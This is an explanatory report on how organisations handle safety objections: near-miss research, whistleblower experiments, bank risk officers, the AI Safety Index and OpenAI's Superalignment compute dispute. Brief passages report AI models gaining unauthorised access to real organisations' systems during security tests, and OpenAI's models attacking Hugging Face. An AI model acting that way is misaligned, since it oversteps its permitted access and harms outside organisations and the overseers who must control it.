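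Not every near miss has this effect. Tinsley and colleagues used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, and found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened, but were more careful when they saw it as one that almost had. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect how careful its readers are, since "monitoring caught the model" and "the model got past two of three controls" can describe the same event.

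Attempts to find the effect elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses changed how people bought and sold insurance when they had to guess what others would do, but made no difference when people valued the insurance on their own. Outside the laboratory, a study of airline records described by Georgetown McDonough School of Business found that American airlines improved between 1990 and 2007 after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

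Managers may be able to counter the effect. In three experiments, messages stressing accountability, caution and the importance of the project led business students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA historically recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of a project. One of the researchers warns in the article that leaders have to act on what they say, because employees notice what managers really value.

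### Paying people to report

Studies of real whistleblowers miss the wrongdoing that nobody discovered, whereas researchers can see all of it in a laboratory. For *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 people at a Californian university and put some of them into "firms" with a manager and two employees. The rest played members of the public. Each firm's members first earned money together, to build some loyalty. The manager could then break a rule, which doubled the firm's shared fund but cost each of six members of the public $1. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee decided whether to report a violation. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

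In some sessions, a report earned a $5 reward, which left the employee $2.50 better off. In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that violations cost it money.

| Public knew of its loss | Public could send faces | Would report, no reward | Would report, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
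| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. The researchers had expected people to worry about looking greedy if the public could judge them for taking money, but found no sign of this. Public judgement discouraged reporting when the public didn't know about the harm, and encouraged it only when the public knew and a reward was offered. Each percentage comes from 20 to 34 employees, so the broad effect of rewards is more reliable than the differences between individual groups.

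If this pattern holds in AI companies, publicity would help a whistleblower most when outsiders understand how the danger affects them. An employee who reveals a flaw in a technical test might get less support than one who reveals a leak of customers' data.

Measures other than cash rewards can also increase reporting. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report all increased reporting, and that fines were the most effective. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, were no less effective than cash.

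Rewards can also backfire among real colleagues. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. When employees believed absent colleagues might be punished, 15% of those offered no payment reported an absence, compared with only 10% of those offered payment. When Fiorin promised the reports would have no consequences, payment raised the rate from 6% to 12%. Employees seemed to share the government's wish to reduce absence but disliked taking money for harming a colleague. A company that pays for internal safety reports might avoid this problem by rewarding people for finding faults in systems, which need not harm a colleague.

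### Protection and credibility

Protection removes a drawback of reporting instead of adding a benefit. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested protection with 648 students in Hamburg, who played 30 rounds of a game in changing groups. In each round, an employer could break a rule for profit and harm a third party. An employee could report the employer, truthfully or not, to a prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half the employees were less productive than a replacement, so their employer had a reason to dismiss them anyway.

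The main comparison was between a game without protection and one in which anyone who filed a report was safe from dismissal. In the table below, each of the first two rows shows the average of the rates for more and less productive employees.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that employees reported | about 70% | about 93% |
| False reports when there was no violation | about 18% | about 60% |
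| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Violations that prosecutors detected | 71% | 62% |

Protection led employees to report many more of the real violations. But less productive employees also filed false reports to save their jobs, and prosecutors investigated fewer reports. Detection did not improve, and employers broke the rule about as often as before.

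The prosecutors' payoffs help to explain their caution. Investigating a true report left them 10 points better off than ignoring it, while investigating a false one left them 20 points worse off. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Reports met that standard only without protection. In general, if investigating a true report gains *b* points and investigating a false one loses *c*, investigating is worthwhile when the share of true reports is above *c*/(*b* + *c*).

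However, false reports can't be the whole explanation. In another version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed a violation. False reports became rare and 76% of reports were true, yet prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports. Prosecutors may have kept distrusting protected reporters after most of the reason for distrust had disappeared.

The researchers also tried a version in which employers had less reason to dismiss less productive employees, and protection nearly doubled the reporting of violations. Prosecutors again became less responsive to reports, but employers paired with less productive employees broke the rule in 32% of cases instead of 50%. Protection can therefore deter misconduct even when it makes reports less credible.

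A company could deal with this trade-off by making reports cheaper to check. In the Hamburg game, halving the cost of a wasted investigation would have lowered the required share of true reports from two-thirds to a half, and the protected reports would have met that threshold. The required share is much lower when the danger is severe. If catching a real problem is worth 100 times the cost of a wasted check, a manager should investigate a report that has only a 1% chance of being right. The same chance does not necessarily justify halting a release, which costs far more than a check.

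### Students and frontier researchers

Experts sometimes make the same errors of judgement as students, as the NASA staff did when they rated the lucky manager. Reporting rates from experiments are harder to apply to AI companies, because they depend on what a person stands to lose. An unrewarded whistleblower in the California experiment gave up $2.50 in a session that paid $29 on average, which is trivial compared with the career, shares and friendships at work that an AI researcher could lose.

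Butler and colleagues found hints that loyalty matters even at such low stakes. Employees whose teammates had contributed more to their joint earnings were less willing to report the manager, although they had met only that day. Schmolke and Utikal found that people who profited from misconduct were less likely to report it than people it harmed. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may belong to both groups, since a rushed release could raise the value of the shares and also cause a disaster that would harm the researcher.

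Repeated contact could help or hurt someone who raises objections. The Hamburg researchers reshuffled their groups every round, so nobody could build a reputation. In a company, managers learn whose warnings tend to be right, which should make a careful objector more credible than an anonymous student. But managers also remember who delayed the last launch and may hold it against that person.

Employees in the whistleblowing experiments also knew that they were reporting a broken rule, and in Hamburg an investigation always revealed the truth. These situations are much more like a manager hiding a test result than a dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release. In such a dispute, both sides may have read the same results and may still disagree after an investigation.

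## Surveys and statistical studies of influence and silence

Bank risk managers do a job much like a safety team's. They can tell traders and executives, who often have large bonuses at stake, that a profitable deal is too dangerous. Large American banks have to publish some details of their senior staff's rank and pay, and the banks' losses show up in their accounts and share prices. Economists can therefore compare a risk department's standing with how the bank later performed.

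### Risk officers in banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American banking groups from 1994 to 2009. They combined six facts about each group into a risk management index. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the group has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the group's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent members has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. The researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves, because they used a statistical technique that finds the combination that best captures how the six facts vary together.

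The pay ratio averaged 31% and leaves out the risk officer's shares and options. It is estimated in most cases, because companies only have to disclose what their five best-paid executives earn, and the risk officer was among them only about a fifth of the time. For the others, Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth-highest executive's ratio and subtracted one percentage point. If a chief executive earned $2 million and the fifth-highest executive $600,000, the risk officer's ratio would be 29%, even if the officer earned half that. This method overstates the relative pay of weak risk officers, which should make a link between pay and safety harder to find.

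Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by the 2008 financial crisis. The banks still differed in the officer's rank and pay and in board oversight.

The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, which is a fairly ordinary difference between two banks, was associated with about 11% less tail risk in the crisis. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the figure was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would shrink an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days to 4.1%.

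It isn't clear which decisions the risk managers changed. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with strong risk departments held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, neither difference was statistically significant once they controlled more fully for bank size.

A bigger problem is that a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer, without the officer having changed anything. Some evidence supports this, because banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments in the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks. To address the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's index with its risk in the following year. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in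 culture.

A bank's appetite for risk can also change, however, so Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk department without affecting its risk in any other way. They chose the reforms that other banks of similar size made between 1998 and 2000, which one bank's growing caution can hardly explain. When they used only the part of each bank's index that these reforms predicted, a higher index still went with lower risk. This is good evidence that risk departments have some effect, but nobody can fully test the assumption that the reforms were related to a bank's risk only through its risk department. In 1999, for example, Congress loosened the rules on what banks could do, which may have changed the risks of large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli believe both that strong departments restrain risk and that cautious banks build strong departments.

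The pay ratio alone was less closely linked to lower risk. Banks with a high ratio before the crisis were more profitable during it, but lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, neither the pay ratio nor board oversight alone was significantly linked to tail risk. These results give an AI company little reason to expect fewer accidents if all it does is raise its head of safety's pay.

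Other researchers have studied individual parts of a risk officer's position, such as pay and reporting lines. Keys and colleagues (2009) found that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had issued mortgages with fewer defaults. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the financial crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

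In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) followed 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks bought more of the new, complicated derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that many of these officers saw derivatives as a way to earn more for a given amount of risk, and that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. Weick and Sutcliffe suspected that the firefighters in New Mexico had relaxed in the same way. Pernell and colleagues measured the effect of creating the post, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much power came with it, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

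### Safety climate and injuries

Outside banking, researchers usually measure attitudes to safety with questionnaires. They ask workers, for example, whether managers fix hazards quickly and whether they ignore the rules when work falls behind schedule. "Safety climate" is the workers' shared perception of how seriously the organisation takes safety.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Work groups with a better climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. Climate could therefore account for about 15% of the differences between groups (the square of the correlation). When researchers used individual workers' perceptions instead of the group's, the correlation was only about −0.14, or 2%. One person's answers may reflect a bad week or a quarrel with a supervisor, and averaging a whole group's answers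 removes much of this noise.

These correlations don't show that a good climate prevents injuries, since someone who has just seen a colleague hurt may well decide that managers don't care about safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated the two effects by checking whether the injuries or the climate measurement came first. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Some questionnaires had also exaggerated the link by including questions about accidents. Of the things the questionnaires measured, managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

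Safety climate still seems to matter in its own right. Clarke (2006), in *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*, found that the link between climate and accidents was consistent only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Climate and accidents probably influence each other. If an AI company surveyed its staff a month after a serious incident, a poor result would partly reflect the incident, and the company would need an earlier survey to tell how much.

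It also matters whose answers reach the board. *Risk Governance, Structures, Culture, and Behavior* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2018) reports a survey of bank employees in which senior staff rated their bank's risk culture markedly higher than junior staff did. Executives who say in good faith that anyone can speak up may be describing only their own experience.

### Why better teams report more errors

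In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, set out to show that well-run hospital teams make fewer mistakes with drugs. She surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals about their teamwork and their nurse managers. Other investigators counted medication errors over six months from patients' charts and what staff told them. The recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units, and the units with better managers and closer teamwork had more recorded errors.

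Edmondson suspected that staff in these units were more willing to talk about errors, not more likely to make them. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. This researcher's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. In some units, nurses said that mistakes were normal and that patient safety depended on reporting them, while in others they expected blame. Edmondson published the results in 1996 in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

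The study covered eight units, so its result is only suggestive. Edmondson also had no independent count of unrecorded errors, so the study can't show that the open units made fewer errors.

*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injuries in 38 contractors' official logs with the injuries for which their workers had made medical claims. The contractors worked on a large American construction site where one insurance programme covered everybody's claims, which provided a count of injuries independent of the logs. Contractors with a poor safety climate had failed to log 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

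If two contractors with these rates each recorded ten injuries, the one with the good climate would actually have had about 19, and the one with the poor climate about 53. Someone comparing their logs would judge them equally safe.

*AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders who want to report risks, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Well-managed companies may both encourage reports and avoid fines, so the reports may not explain the whole difference. Still, a fall in complaints could easily mean that employees are afraid to complain.

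AI developers have the same problem with incidents. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests that staff had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic came across the fourth in August 2026 while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company that had never searched could truthfully say it knew of no such cases. To compare two companies' incident counts, an outsider would need to know how many transcripts each had checked and what its staff had looked for.

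### Who exposes wrongdoing and what happens to them

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people from a range of businesses, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of getting a reputation as a complainer or troublemaker.

Employees who do speak up are nevertheless an important source of information about fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American financial regulator, about 7%. Financial rewards seemed to make a difference. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can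 often claim part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Laboratory studies also suggest that rewards encourage reporting.

When the name of an employee who spoke up became known, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities in 82% of cases. The study covers only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many employees reported a problem that was then fixed quietly, or how many said nothing.

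*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many frauds go undiscovered. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the failure of its client Enron, its other clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny from investors and journalists. More old frauds came to light at these companies than at similar ones that had used other auditors. The economists found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, so they attributed the difference to the extra scrutiny and concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. A similar method might work for overruled safety objections if a court or regulator suddenly gained access to one AI company's internal messages but not to its rivals'.

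Beri and Baker (2026) studied individual whistleblowers in more detail in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to record 58 facts about the person, the employer and the outcome. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range. For instance, they were sure that employers or others had retaliated against 17 of the 30 whistleblowers but could not tell in three cases, so they put the share who faced retaliation at between 57% and 67%.

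| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% could expect some financial benefit. The whistleblowers with grudges were right about the wrongdoing, though managers sometimes use a grudge as a reason to ignore a complaint.

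Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Other evidence cited by AIWI suggests that reporting internally first is even more common. In the SEC's report for 2021, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. An outside disclosure is therefore often a sign that an internal report has already failed.

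Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. The bias towards famous cases probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story. It may also inflate the retaliation figure, because concerns that managers accept rarely become public. An ordinary employee who raises a concern probably faces a risk of retaliation well below 57%, though neither this dataset nor the fraud study can be used to estimate it.

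Far more reports fail than become famous. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 people. Many of the tips were surely mistaken or trivial, but some of the senders may have taken the same personal risk as those who were rewarded.

### Interviews with AI staff, 2021 to 2023

The first detailed studies of dissent in AI companies were about "responsible AI" or ethics teams, which worked mainly on problems such as bias and privacy. Most of the interviews took place before the companies published frontier safety policies, but they are still useful because the interviewees describe obstacles that don't depend on the kind of risk a team works on.

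Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Much of the responsible AI work was reactive, often beginning only after bad publicity or outside pressure. Companies judged their staff by measures such as revenue and product growth, which did not count prevented harms. Some practitioners did the work on top of their official jobs. Practitioners wanted companies to build it into ordinary product decisions and to settle in advance who was accountable.

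For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. These workers often had no formal power over a product, so they had to persuade each product team to cooperate. This was difficult because product teams cared most about launch dates and ethical problems were hard to express in the numbers that managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships, so a worker might spend months winning over a product manager who then moved to another team. Workers personally bore the risk of objecting, and those from marginalised groups felt this risk most.

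*It's About Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) looked beyond specialists, surveying 115 people who worked on software and interviewing 21, on five continents. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Most recognised ethical problems easily, but many lacked the power to do anything about them, so training staff to notice such problems would not have helped them much. Some could not afford to lose their income, and others needed the job to keep a visa.

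All three studies relied on volunteers, who may have had more complaints than their colleagues. The researchers also heard only the volunteers' side of each dispute. A product manager might have remembered the same dispute as a vague request that arrived two days before a launch.

### Surveys of reporting channels

Research on staff at frontier companies is more recent, and there is much less of it. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) led a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI had interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies, and reported that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected that using them would bring subtle, indirect consequences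 rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing.

That last detail suggests that employees who want to learn about a confidential channel may reveal themselves by asking. But AIWI gave no percentages, and it published these findings as part of a campaign. People who distrust their employer are also probably more likely to talk to a whistleblower support group. The findings show that some insiders are unaware of the channels or afraid of them, but they give little indication of how many.

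AIWI has also designed a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. According to AIWI, the survey covers what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Respondents can skip any question, including the name of their employer. This anonymity makes honest answers more likely but impostors harder to exclude. To keep them out, AIWI recruits through trusted routes, checks the answers for suspicious patterns and includes trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

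### What the AI Safety Index measures

The most prominent comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey the institute sent out. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey.

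One of the six areas is governance and accountability, most of which concerns staff dissent. The reviewers considered the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. They could weight these factors as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale ran from A, for clear and enforceable accountability at every level, to F, for no credible system. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

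To help the reviewers, the institute's staff scored each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. The table shows the four companies with the highest averages.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
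| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Average policy score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Overall governance grade | B | C | C− | D+ |

The other five companies averaged 1.0 or less. Alibaba Cloud received a D− for governance, and xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

A low policy score can mean a bad policy or an unpublished one, because the institute gave zero wherever it found no information. Every company scored zero for tracking things such as retaliation and the satisfaction of people who had reported concerns. The companies may not track these things, or some may track them without publishing the results. Publishing them would not be unusual. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

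Scores can also change a lot with the evidence available. AIWI reports that an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. In the institute's index, Google has the second-highest policy score, just behind Anthropic's. The two evaluations used different criteria, and much of Google's score in the index comes from its answers to the institute's survey rather than a public policy. A company with the same policy that ignored the survey would have scored much lower.

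Policy scores of 5.4 to 5.7 are practically equal, so something else must explain why Anthropic received a B and Google DeepMind a C−. Legal structure and openness probably account for some of the gap. The reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. But the evidence on companies' records is uneven. It includes disputes unrelated to AI, such as a British sales employee's case against Google, which a tribunal dismissed. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, it contains no known cases of retaliation. Some reviewers thought this left them with nothing to judge, while others mentioned it as a point in the companies' favour. The institute's description of good practice also includes few public leaks, on the grounds that a healthy company resolves problems internally, although employees may also leak little because they are afraid.

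The institute's own standard asks for a better measure, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it gave the reviewers on the nine companies' cultures consists of lawsuits, dismissals, restrictive agreements, leaks and public statements, and includes no such survey. None of the four governance indicators covers a safety team's headcount, compute or pay, so a company could cut all three without directly affecting its grade.

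Readers can easily make too much of small differences in the overall grades, which combine all six areas. OpenAI's score of 2.28 earned it a C, and 2.3 would have earned a C+. The overall grade also partly reflects how far a company agrees and cooperates with the institute, because the information-sharing area counts whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither affects the governance grade. Gonzales adds that the grades don't certify any model as safe and that the evidence stops on 3 June 2026. The grades therefore don't reflect the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July.

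Ellul and Yerramilli could test their index against banks' later losses. The equivalent for AI companies would be to test whether those with better governance grades later had fewer serious incidents, but companies that look harder for incidents will also find more. Staff surveys that allowed comparison between companies would partly avoid this problem. AIWI's new survey won't allow such comparison, because AIWI has promised not to compare or rank employers, so that respondents have no reason to make their own company look better or worse.

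## How AI safety teams have gained and lost people, compute and authority

AI companies rarely publish how many people or how much compute their safety teams have, and the AI Safety Index's governance grades leave both out. Most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, leaks and a few disputes. The best documented dispute concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI publicly promised the team a fifth of the company's compute when the team began, and it lasted less than a year.

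### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, set a goal of doing this within four years. OpenAI's methods at the time relied on people judging a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and run it on a vast scale. As a final test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the team's methods detected them.

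The plan needed a lot of compute, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The size of the promise depends on how one reads "secured to date". The phrase seems to limit the promise to capacity that OpenAI owned or had contracted for by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

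The differences are large when a company is growing quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's computing capacity tripled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 3, 9 and 27 in the next three, for a total of 40 over the four years. The table shows the share of each year's compute that safety research would receive under four readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
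|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The first reading would give the team 40 times as much computing power as the third. Under the third, the team would have the same computing power in its last year as in its first, while the models it was supposed to control had been trained with far more.

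The last reading also makes the promise almost impossible to break before the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still claimed to be on course. If capacity had tripled yearly, the company could deliver the whole amount in the final year with less than 1% of that year's compute. It could also count work by other teams, because it had promised the compute to "solving the problem" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

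### Refused requests

About six people who knew the Superalignment team's work all told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the 2023 compute. OpenAI's managers set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could request extra "flex" compute. Managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

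The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortages of compute began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If so, the team had depended on Sutskever's influence to get any of the fifth of the company's compute it had been promised, and losing him made an existing weakness worse.

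In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by describing a different approach to safety, which put more weight on rigorously testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

The law professor Salib concludes in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that OpenAI had probably put profit ahead of public safety. Salib finds it implausible that the company simply closed a team it no longer needed, since both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work at OpenAI if their research had become obsolete.

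A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was short of compute for everything except its main products. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes similar refusals outside safety. People close to Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, said that its leaders had turned down appeals for more computing power and staff, and Tworek left in January 2026. Another former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen" when working on anything but the main projects. Managers may therefore have refused the safety team for the same reasons they refused other researchers, although OpenAI had made those other researchers no public promise.

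### Closures and reorganisations

Several companies have closed or divided teams with "responsible", "ethics" or "alignment" in their names.

| Company | Team | Year | Reported size | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | 2022 | About two dozen | Many moved to other teams |
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | 2023 | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | Microsoft laid off the last members |
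| Meta | Responsible AI | 2023 | No reliable figure | Most moved to generative AI products |
| Google | Responsible Innovation | 2024 | No reliable figure | Google divided them between departments |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | 2024 | About 25 | Moved to other teams |
| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | 2024 | No reliable figure | Moved to other teams |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | 2026 | 7 | Moved to other teams |

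These teams did different jobs. Those at Microsoft, Meta and Google mostly looked for harms such as bias in current products. The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The Mission Alignment team promoted OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Closing that team may have had little effect on how OpenAI tests models.

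Closing a team also doesn't necessarily mean that a company does less safety work overall. When Microsoft laid off the last seven members of Ethics and Society, it said that the number of people working on responsible AI elsewhere in the company had risen. A few months later it counted nearly 350, more than a third of them full time. By that count, the company had closed a small part of its effort, though most of the people counted had a different main job.

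OpenAI also lost safety staff outside the teams it closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk (Fortune, 2024).

Companies usually defend these changes by arguing that safety staff are more effective when they work inside other teams. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the end of Mission Alignment as part of a wider move to integrate such work across research and product. The argument has some merit. A safety engineer who sits with a product team can object while the design is still easy to change, whereas a central team may first see the model a week before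 launch. Product staff also find it harder to treat safety as somebody else's job.

The disadvantage is that a manager with a launch date may now set the safety engineer's priorities and pay. There may also be nobody left to defend a separate compute budget or pursue a long project that no product needs. Spreading staff around could therefore strengthen some safety work, such as testing a chatbot for offensive answers, but end long-term research like Superalignment's. To judge a particular reorganisation, an outsider would need to know how many of the reassigned people still worked full time on safety a year later and which of their old projects had survived, but companies don't usually disclose this.

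In July 2026 OpenAI reorganized its safety teams again, merging them with research. They now answer to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* objects to this chain of command, which resembles the one at NASA's Marshall center before the Challenger accident, where the head of reliability answered to the director who developed the hardware. Chen acknowledged in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them in much shorter cycles, which increased the demands on safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the end of the month.

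### OpenAI's pauses

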